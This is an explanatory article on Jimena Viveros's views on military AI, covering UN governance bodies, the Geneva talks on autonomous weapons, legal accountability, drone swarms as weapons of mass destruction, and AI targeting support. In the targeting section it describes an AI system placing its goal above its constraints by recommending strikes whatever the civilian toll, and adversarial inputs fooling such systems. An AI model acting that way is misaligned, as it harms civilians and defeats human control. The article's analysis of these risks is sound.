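# Jimena Viveros on military AI, peace and security at the UN

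## Who Jimena Viveros is, and the law and UN bodies behind her work

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez is a Mexican international lawyer who writes on artificial intelligence in war and on how the United Nations should govern AI. In October 2023 she joined the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of outside experts who published their final report in September 2024. In her articles she defends four main positions: that an autonomous weapon can kill unlawfully and leave nobody legally answerable, that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, that armed forces should not use AI to support targeting, and that the UN needs an AI body with enforcement powers. All four build on rules of war that states wrote long before AI and concern negotiations that were still unfinished in December 2026.

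### Career

Viveros studied law at the Iberoamerican University in Mexico City and took a master's degree in public international law at Leiden. Her biography in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists work at the International Criminal Court, the ad hoc tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the UN mission that verified the disarmament of the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. She traces her motivation to a job with a non-governmental organisation in Palestine when she was about 20. She encountered "complete impunity" for breaches of law there, she said in an interview for Carnegie Council's *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency* (2025). In Mexico she held posts at director-general level in the security and finance ministries and became chief of staff and head legal adviser to Justice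 Loretta Ortiz of the Supreme Court. She held the Supreme Court post when she joined the Advisory Body, but a later profile, OECD's *Jimena Viveros*, lists it as a past one.

She now runs IQuilibriumAI, a consultancy on AI, peace and security, and heads the HumAIne Foundation, which works with AI developers in the Global South. She is also a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert group that the Dutch government launched in 2023. Much of this record probably comes from Viveros herself. The fullest account, *Jimena Viveros* on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), matches HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner* almost word for word, so neither corroborates the other. The UN biography confirms the international posts and the Supreme Court job but does not mention her title of co-lead for peace and security on the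 Advisory Body. That title comes from the ICRAC profile.

### The weapons, the software and the law of war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have argued over the wording for years. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. For example, a drone sent to find and strike a certain type of radar is an autonomous weapon, because its crew chose the type but nobody chose the particular radar it hits.

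A decision support system analyses data, such as drone video or phone records, and recommends targets or actions to a human, who makes the final decision. The UN talks on autonomous weapons do not cover these systems, although they may affect who dies as much as the weapons do.

Military writers classify systems by the human operator's role. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human *on the loop*, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *off the loop*, nobody can intervene. These labels describe a formal arrangement, which can differ greatly from what happens in practice. An operator with a few seconds to veto each strike is on the loop but may have almost no influence. An operator in the loop may have just as little because of automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output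 without checking it properly.

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies whatever technology is used. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. The people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

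These duties fall on people, and autonomy makes them harder to carry out. A commander who orders an air strike weighs a known target against known surroundings, but one who activates an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement in advance, perhaps hours before the strike and without knowing exactly where it will fall. Supporters of the technology answer that the commander can limit the area, the duration and the type of target enough for the judgement to hold. States disagree about how tight those limits must be and whether existing rules already require them.

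Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own weapons review and need not publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Software also complicates these reviews because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

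### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. According to the UN, he chose its 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations; they came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired it. Other members included senior staff of Microsoft and OpenAI, officials from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and academics from Moscow and Beijing. The group could only analyse and recommend. On the day of its launch, Henshall (2023) wrote in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that it would have little power itself, though its advice could shape a future UN agency.

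An interim report in December 2023 set out principles for international governance and the functions institutions would have to perform. The final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*, turned these into seven proposals, which the OECD describes as "light institutional mechanisms" to complement existing efforts. States had their first chance to act on the proposals at the Summit of the Future in New York, held the same month the final report came out. There they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

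| Recommendation | Purpose | Treatment in the Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Impartial annual reports on capabilities, risks and trends | Commitment to establish it |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | Regular UN meetings of governments and others | Commitment to start it |
| AI standards exchange | A shared register of definitions and technical standards | No exchange; a call on standards bodies to collaborate |
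| Capacity development network | Training, computing power and data for countries that lack them | No network; support for partnerships with similar aims |
| Global fund for AI | Money to close the same gaps | No fund; a request for options for voluntary financing |
| Global AI data framework | Common principles for the data that train AI | No AI framework; a working group on data governance in general |
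| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Coordination inside the UN | A request for a proposal for a wider digital office |

Viveros overstated the outcome when she told the Carnegie Council in June 2025 that the summit had adopted all seven recommendations. States committed to two, the panel and the dialogue, and took up the other five in a weaker or different form. States still had to decide how the two bodies would work, and Viveros acknowledged in the same answer that they were still discussing both.

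The General Assembly took that decision in August 2025. The scientific panel now has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The closest equivalent to the AI office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers digital technology as a whole. It opened on 1 January 2025 under Amandeep Singh Gill, a member of the Advisory Body and previously the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

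These bodies offer little on military AI, Viveros's main subject, because the General Assembly limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses of AI. None of the bodies has power over a state. The Advisory Body's final report discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one, so the "AI Guardian" with binding powers that Viveros advocates is her own proposal.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

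States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block any step. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work.

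In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, the group's main early product. They affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They also restated the existing duty to review new weapons. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a human must have, which would be the central question for a treaty.

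In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to regulate all others. Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulation the two-tier approach. In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

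The parties responded more cautiously a month later. They told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The last phrase allowed governments that oppose a treaty to take part in drafting what might become one. The mandate was the group's first to run for three years, and the parties wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

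Supporters of a treaty meanwhile took the matter to the General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against. A second resolution, 79/62, passed a year later by 166 votes to three and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The resolutions did not oblige any state to negotiate, but they showed how large the majority was and brought in states that have never joined the Convention.

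Late on 4 September 2026 the group of experts adopted its report by consensus. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had thought that the experts might well fail to agree, and that even if they succeeded, treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed the report as agreement on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. The following week the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the report includes a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability, as transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

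In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Governments also interpreted the agreed text differently. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control takes. Türkiye, according to another UN transcript, said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. If Türkiye's reading prevails, the September text adds little to the 2019 principles.

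The parties then had to decide what to do with it. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the UN for a new resolution on the subject.

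The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without keeping to either timetable for a treaty. The expert group received a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States argued for voluntary norms. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that Russia considered existing law sufficient and that its procedural objections caused some formal meetings to be cancelled. She also counted Israel among the opponents, with around 100 countries on the other side.

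The target that Guterres and Spoljaric set has failed, because 2026 will end without a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Her more hopeful view has some basis, since the old mandate was for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself, with a date attached. But the consensus rule still stands, so any one government can hold the text to a voluntary framework in 2028.

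Farge reported that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a process outside the Convention. Governments negotiated separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after they could not get the bans through the Convention. The General Assembly could also convene a conference that decides by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But major military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, have not joined any of these three treaties.

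## Responsibility for autonomous weapons, and drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In 2021 the National Autonomous University of Mexico published Viveros's 108-page book *Autonomous weapons systems: The Accountability Conundrum*. The conundrum, which lawyers also call the accountability gap, is that when a machine acting without human control causes an unlawful result, nobody is legally answerable, because the law cannot hold a machine responsible. In a 2022 Spanish article, *La inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad internacional de los Estados*, Viveros proposed closing the gap through state responsibility, the rules that determine when a country has broken international law and owes reparation. These rules apply to states and do not impose prison sentences on individuals.

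### Attribution and breach

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Viveros takes both conditions from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but many reflect customary law, which binds states without their signature.

Attribution matters because a state can act only through people. The conduct of soldiers, police and other state organs always counts as the state's, even if they disobey orders. Viveros cites the *Caire* case of 1929, in which two Mexican soldiers killed a Frenchman who refused to give them money. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as soldiers and the means it gave them. A private company's conduct counts if the state has given it public authority and it is exercising that authority. The conduct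 of other private people counts only in special cases, mainly if the state directs or controls them or later adopts what they did as its own.

International courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that violations by the contra rebels, whom the United States had financed, trained and armed, were attributable to the United States only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's actions as well as supporting it. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, so a government that sues another in that court still has to show effective control.

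Viveros follows the jurist James Crawford in holding that a claimant need not prove fault or damage to establish a breach, unless the particular obligation requires it. The ban on genocide, for example, requires a specific intent. The general rule helps victims of autonomous weapons, since a machine has no intentions to prove.

Viveros then considers machines that nobody fully controls. Designers may be unable to trace how such a machine reached a decision, and control passes between different people from development to use. Drawing on a lecture by the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin, Viveros considers a system's conduct clearly attributable to a state if the state's agent genuinely controls the system. Attribution has no solid basis if an operator's supervision is only nominal and nobody else has meaningful control, and it may be too remote if a private manufacturer has the real control. But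 it can rest on senior officials' decision to deploy the system. If no human controls the machine at all, direct attribution would work only if the law treated the machine as an agent of the state, an idea she calls controversial and a mistaken humanising of the technology.

Even if a machine's conduct cannot be attributed to a state, Viveros argues that the state can be responsible for failing to prevent the harm. States must review new weapons, regulate companies, and investigate and punish violations, and a state that neglects these duties is responsible for its own omission. In the *Tehran hostages* case, for example, Iran was responsible for leaving the US embassy unprotected even before it endorsed the people who had seized it. Viveros acknowledges that a state is not responsible if it took reasonable measures and the harm happened anyway.

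### One bus, three users

Suppose that an autonomous weapon mistakes a school bus for a military lorry and destroys it.

If soldiers in a state's army launched the weapon, their decision is attributable to the state. It is harder to establish that the state breached its obligations. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. If the army skipped its weapons review, or released the weapon near a school as lessons ended, the state has probably also failed in its duties of precaution and prevention. If the army did everything feasible and the weapon failed in a way nobody could foresee, the state may owe nothing.

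A company might have operated the weapon instead. If the state had authorised the company to use force on its behalf, for instance to guard a base, the attack is attributable to the state in the same way. Otherwise the victims' government has to show that the state directed or controlled that particular operation, and a general security contract would not prove it. A claim that the state failed to prevent the attack is more promising here, because a state that let the company use such weapons and never checked them could be responsible for that omission.

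A foreign sponsor that supplied an armed group with the weapon and trained the crew would not be responsible for the group's conduct under *Nicaragua*, but might be under *Tadić* if it also helped to plan the group's campaign. Either way, the sponsor may have breached its duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. The state where the group operates must take reasonable measures to stop it. If that state did so and the group has no sponsor, the victims cannot hold any state responsible unless the group later becomes the government, in which case its earlier conduct is attributed to the state.

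The answers on attribution would be the same if the weapon were a mortar instead of a drone. Viveros's scenarios are about people's control over a machine, which is a different question from the one in *Nicaragua* and *Tadić*, where the issue was a state's control over people. The law requires no proof of control for a state's own army. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a warring state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Viveros's scenario of senior officials who decide to deploy the weapon also covers almost every military use, because armies rarely field a weapon without such a decision.

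The gap is therefore much narrower for states than she suggests. But *The regulation of artificial intelligence and the responsibility of States* (2025) lists attribution among the main problems of military AI. This concern is most convincing when private companies or armed groups use the weapon, or when nobody knows who launched it.

### Individual guilt

The gap is more serious in criminal law. *Requirement of Mens Rea for War Crimes* (Ramírez García de León, 2021) examines it under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events, and knowing that it might occur is not enough.

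A commander who orders an autonomous weapon to attack civilians is guilty, just as if he had used a rifle. But Ramírez García de León also imagines a commander whose weapon almost attacked a hospital in its last battle. The commander sends it against an airbase beside a village anyway, and it destroys the village. He was reckless, but that would probably not be enough to convict him at the Court.

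Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It does not solve the problem, because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a weapon is an object that nobody can punish. A programmer who deliberately makes the weapon misidentify targets could be liable, but may have done so years before the war began, and a war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict.

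Ramírez García de León suggests that the Rome Statute may have to cover people who foresee a risk and accept it, and that other courts may already be better placed to try them. He also argues that a failure without a guilty human is a malfunction or negligence rather than a crime, and worries more about war criminals who blame the machine. This narrows the gap, because a pilot who bombs the bus by honest mistake is not a war criminal either. But autonomous weapons could make deaths from carelessness more common, and the Court's rules deal poorly with those. State responsibility doesn't solve this problem, because it can make a government pay but leaves the reckless commander unpunished.

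### Missing law or missing proof

Rodríguez Bustamante (2026), a Peruvian diplomat and lawyer, argues in *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones* that the law has no gap. In his view, the acts of military units are in principle attributable to the state even when the units use algorithms, and the difficulty is proving what happened. For the bus, investigators would need to know who launched the weapon, what targets it was set to attack, what its sensors recorded and whether anyone could have stopped it. The army that fired it would probably hold most of that information.

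He wants states to assess risks and set operating limits before use, audit their systems regularly, and keep records from which others can reconstruct a decision. Esther Reed similarly calls for a mechanism that can assign accountability in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*. Rodríguez Bustamante concedes that governments have strategic reasons to keep such evidence secret. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice made it easier for Britain to prove its case by letting it rely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania alone controlled the waters where mines had struck British ships.

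This reply is right about most claims against states. It is weaker on individual guilt, because even perfect records of the attack on the village would prove only that the commander was reckless.

Better records would not help either if a careful army's weapon fails in a way no one could foresee. Strict liability, which Viveros raises, would help, because a state would have to pay for the harm a dangerous activity causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Her precedents from environmental law do not impose strict liability. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice required due diligence and found that Uruguay had monitored the mills as it should. In *Di Sarno v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered what the authorities should have done to regulate a dangerous activity. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a closer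 model, since it makes a state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, without proof of fault. States created that rule by treaty and would have to do the same for weapons.

### The case against swarms

In April 2024 Viveros extended her argument about loss of control to drone swarms, groups of drones that share information and act as one unit. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article for the law blog Opinio Juris, she argued that large swarms belong in the same legal category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

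Viveros begins with a 1977 General Assembly resolution that defines weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". The resolution gives no threshold, so she turns to two judges of the International Court of Justice. In 1996 Mohamed Shahabuddeen wrote that nuclear weapons could "kill millions" with a single use and could not comply with humanitarian law. In 2016 Antônio Cançado Trindade wrote that weapons of mass destruction cause unnecessary suffering and that nobody can confine their effects to military targets.

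Viveros argues that swarms can meet both descriptions. They can grow from a few drones to thousands, so at some size their destructive power equals that of the listed weapons, whatever munitions they carry. At that size no operator can meaningfully control every drone, which makes the swarm unpredictable. The drones can also spread errors to one another. In her example, one faulty drone selects a school bus as a target and passes the mistake on, and the others attack more school buses. She concludes that large swarms are inherently indiscriminate and disproportionate and would never pass a weapons review.

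She accepts that the label would bring no immediate general restriction. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty would apply at once, however, because they forbid states to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or on the ocean floor. She hopes the label's stigma would deter states and build support for a ban. She also argues that deploying such a swarm would be a crime against humanity, even in peacetime, when the law of war crimes does not apply.

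### Where the legal argument breaks down

Both judges dissented, so their opinions do not state the Court's position. In 1996 the majority found the use of nuclear weapons generally contrary to humanitarian law but reached no conclusion about their use by a state whose survival was at stake. In 2016 the Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' case without ruling on its substance. Shahabuddeen's opinion counts against Viveros's argument, because no swarm yet built could kill millions in a single use.

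She also treats indiscriminate effect as evidence of mass destruction, but a weapon can have either property without the other. An anti-personnel mine can kill a soldier or a child, whoever steps on it, yet nobody classes it as a weapon of mass destruction. A nuclear torpedo fired at warships in mid-ocean would be a weapon of mass destruction even though it might kill only combatants.

A large swarm does not have to be indiscriminate either. An operator who cannot steer each drone can still limit the area, duration and type of target for all of them. Designers could require several drones to identify a target independently before any of them attacks, which would make it harder for one drone's error to spread. These safeguards might fail in combat, but whether they do depends on the design and the setting. Viveros therefore goes too far when she says that swarms would "never" pass a review.

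Her claim about crimes against humanity is the weakest. The Rome Statute requires a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians, a state or organisational policy behind it, and a perpetrator who knows that his act is part of the attack. A government that sends a swarm to kill the inhabitants of a town meets these conditions, as it would if it sent men with rifles. The swarm's mistaken attack on school buses doesn't meet them, because nobody directed the swarm against civilians.

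Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would add little protection under the treaties she cites. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Seabed Treaty covers drones launched from land against a town. She also mentions Security Council Resolution 1540, on preventing proliferation, but that resolution names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the classification would not extend it to swarms.

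### How destructive a swarm could be

A thousand drones carrying 3 kg of explosive each deliver 3 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of explosive, which would take five million such drones to carry.

However, an explosive's weight is a poor guide to how many people it would kill, because a single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on places it has already destroyed. The area a blast devastates grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the explosive's weight, so five million times the weight covers only about 29,000 times the area. About 29,000 drones spread evenly over a city would therefore match the bomb's blast, though not its heat and radiation. Killing as many people could take fewer drones, because they can seek people out, or more, because an army can shoot down or jam many of them.

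If each of the thousand drones killed one person, the toll would be far below that of the Hiroshima bomb, which had killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945, but close to that of the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta in Syria, which killed more than 1,400 by the US government's count. The 1977 definition includes chemical weapons, and Viveros's comparison is much stronger with those than with the atomic bomb.

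Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drones and weapons of mass destruction, had made much of her case four years earlier. In a study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he applied the label only to swarms that are armed and fully autonomous. He excluded drones that humans coordinate directly or program in advance, whereas Viveros's definition includes swarms in which an operator controls each drone. He also thought swarms would make poor strategic deterrents because so many defences exist. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he added that swarms could more easily distinguish military from civilian targets at sea.

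Kallenborn has been more careful about scale, too. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a notice for his talk at a University of Maryland research centre, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear ones. Elsewhere he concedes that swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons. He also sees a flaw in the UN definition that Viveros relies on. An assassin used a pellet of ricin, a toxin, to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, so if "comparable" means comparable to any chemical or biological weapon, a handgun would count as a weapon of mass destruction.

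Jutta Weber raises a similar concern in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023), writing that autonomous weapons in general have the potential of weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn reports, however, that some scholars want to abandon that category because it groups together weapons that work differently and because governments can exploit it to justify intervention. Adding swarms would make the category even more varied.

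Anyone who classes drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction because of their scale also has to explain why other weapons do not qualify. American incendiary bombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, yet incendiaries are still considered conventional weapons. The best answer comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kallenborn quotes as saying that with autonomous weapons "you can launch as many as you want." The Tokyo raid took some 300 bombers and their crews. If a handful of people could kill as many with a swarm, mass killing would no longer require many willing participants. This is a better reason to treat swarms differently than the loss of operator control, and it would hold even if the swarm never made a mistake.

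Real swarms have come nowhere near that. The United States tested 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones in 2016. Kallenborn cites a 2018 flight of 2,018 Intel drones as evidence that swarms scale easily, but those drones flew a planned light show and selected no targets. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* says Israel was the first to use a swarm in combat, in May 2021. By Viveros's own account, that swarm located Hamas militants and passed their positions to missile units on the ground, which carried out the strikes.

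Russia's attack on Ukraine on the night of 7 September 2025 shows that launching a large number of drones at a defended country does not by itself cause mass destruction. Ukraine's air force said that Russia launched 810 drones and decoys, of which it stopped 747. The attack also included missiles, but killed only a handful of people. The drones were not a swarm in Viveros's sense, however, and better coordination might have got more of them through.

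## AI that recommends military targets

Viveros objects to large drone swarms because nobody can control every drone. She also objects to decision support systems, even though the software only recommends a target and a person approves or rejects it. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), an article for the ICRC's law blog, she argued that armed forces should not rely on AI to identify, select or engage targets. In November 2025, at Carnegie Council's panel *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), she called decision support systems "the most dangerous systems" because armies already use them and people can delegate decisions to them more easily and on a larger scale.

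### How a civilian gets onto the list

Her main example is a hypothetical army that wants to find people who work with known enemy commanders. It gives the system surveillance footage, intercepted communications, photographs, social media connections and records of the places people visit. The system compares these with patterns it learned in training and picks out people who resemble known collaborators. It may then recommend an action, such as bombing the building where they live, and an officer decides whether to do it.

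Some errors come from the training data. Viveros warns that if the data lack diversity, the system may single out members of an ethnic group or treat every civilian man as a combatant. She is also concerned about synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real records. When one model produces the training data for another, people lose track of what the second model has learned, which she calls a black box within a black box. That description fits some synthetic data but not all. An engineer who generates pictures of a tank in snow knows what each picture shows and may have no other way to get enough of them.

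Other errors arise when the system looks for matches. Viveros defines brittleness as the inability to perform correctly on data unlike any the system has seen before. In her example, enemy fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, and the system begins to treat all school buses or ambulances as legitimate targets. The system could also put a civilian on the list because of a trivial link, such as having gone to the same school as a commander, or because of a hallucination, in which it detects a pattern that does not exist.

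The recommendation may be wrong even if the person is a fighter. Viveros uses "misalignment" to mean that a system places its goal above the constraints on it. A system with the goal of eliminating enemy combatants might recommend a strike regardless of how many civilians it would kill. The system also bases its forecasts on past behaviour, but an attacker has to judge whether a target is legitimate at the time of the attack. A house that was a command post last week may shelter a family today. The enemy can also mount an adversarial attack by feeding the system inputs designed to fool it, for example into classifying civilian infrastructure as a military objective.

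All of these failures occur in AI systems, but Viveros does not show how often they occur in targeting. The sources she links for her technical claims include an IBM explainer on hallucinations and a blog post on why AI will never be perfect. She also writes about AI as if it were a single technology. A program that recognises tanks in drone video and a language model that summarises intercepted calls are likely to fail in different ways, and an army could reasonably use one and reject the other.

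### Why human approval may not help

Viveros doubts that the officer will catch the mistakes, because of automation bias. She quotes research finding that military personnel who work with a machine under time pressure "typically privilege action over non-action", and she adds that they do so without thoroughly checking its output. The problem gets worse when an AI system proposes many targets quickly, which in her view reduces human control to pressing a button. She concludes that AI in targeting could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons.

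Volume matters because checking a long list carefully takes time. To use invented numbers, suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong, so 500 people are wrongly listed. Twenty officers, each working ten hours a day, could check the whole list in less than a day if they spent one minute on each name. If such a short check catches one error in ten, 450 of the 500 remain. Checking each name for half an hour might catch eight in ten and leave 100, but it would take the same officers 25 days. An army at war will be under strong pressure to choose the one-minute check.

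The 5% in this example is the share of recommendations that are wrong, which can be much higher than the system's error rate. In a city with a million adults, 10,000 of them fighters, a system that classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly would flag 9,900 fighters. It would also flag 1% of the 990,000 civilians, another 9,900 people, so half the list would be wrong. A commander who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily miss this.

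Automation bias is well established. In a flight-simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in the late 1990s, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that their other instruments did not confirm. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study of a security task, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

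The experiment suggests that automation bias depends partly on what people know, so training might reduce it. Governments seem to take a similar view. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), a summary of states' submissions to the Secretary-General, attributes automation bias to insufficient operator training. But training cannot give an officer more than a minute per name. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake, so we cannot infer from the results how often officers in a war would approve a bad target.

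An AI system can also mislead officers who don't accept its recommendation outright. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the military AI commission on which Viveros sits, describes anchoring bias, in which a system's first estimate of casualties influences later judgements even after new data contradict it. The commission also warns that commanders who depend on AI may lose the ability to assess proportionality unaided. If that happened, longer checks would gradually become less useful.

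### Reviews, biometrics and secrecy

Viveros wants states to review decision support systems as rigorously as any weapon, because the systems influence decisions to use force. She also thinks these reviews may not be enough, since they weren't designed for this kind of software and armies are in effect testing it in the field. A state could reply that Article 36 covers only weapons and the means and methods of warfare, and that a program which only analyses data is none of these. GC REAIM applies the duty to review to AI systems that count as means or methods of warfare, which leaves open whether such a program counts. Viveros has the better argument where software proposes both the target and the strike, because a review of the missile alone would miss the software, which is the part most likely to cause an unlawful attack.

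Her second legal point concerns biometric data, such as facial images and fingerprints. Technology companies sell models to armed forces, and Viveros thinks they have probably trained these models on personal information that could now help select targets. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live biometric identification in public places, but the 1949 Geneva Conventions have no specific rules on biometric data. She therefore argues that human rights law should apply alongside humanitarian law, a view the commission shares. The lack of specific rules mainly affects how armies collect and keep the data. An army that kills a civilian because it did too little to verify a facial match already breaks humanitarian law's rule of precaution.

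Viveros also argues that secrecy makes oversight futile. Armed forces often refuse to disclose how their systems work or what data trained them, and she distrusts any success rate they advertise because a system that keeps learning keeps changing. She is too pessimistic about testing, since an army can freeze one version of the software, test it, and retest it after each update. Inspectors with security clearance could check the results. But outsiders who never see the results cannot tell whether an army has been careful.

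Secrecy also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Decision support systems should not create an accountability gap, because a person approves each attack, but Viveros notes that militaries can describe civilian deaths as collateral damage and say they "believed" the system was reliable. Without records of what the officer saw and checked, investigators would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Compared with human targeting

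Viveros gives no measured error rate for any targeting system and does not compare AI with people working alone. This is the largest weakness in her case, because people make the same kinds of mistake as these systems. In August 2021, American analysts in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing, and recommended a strike that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An AI system that flagged an innocent explanation for his movements might have prevented the strike.

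According to the United Nations summary, several governments told the Secretary-General that AI could make fewer errors than humans, improve commanders' understanding of the civilian surroundings and make operations more precise. Some thought it could also help investigate civilian deaths. GC REAIM accepts that AI might help commanders estimate collateral damage and choose precautions, or help humanitarian workers locate civilians and find safe routes for them.

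But these are mostly predictions. The commission found "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. It also wrote that empirical evidence shows repeated failures to comply with humanitarian law, but its support for this is weak, because the footnotes cite Viveros's own 2021 book on accountability and a survey of national AI policies, and neither is a study of military strikes.

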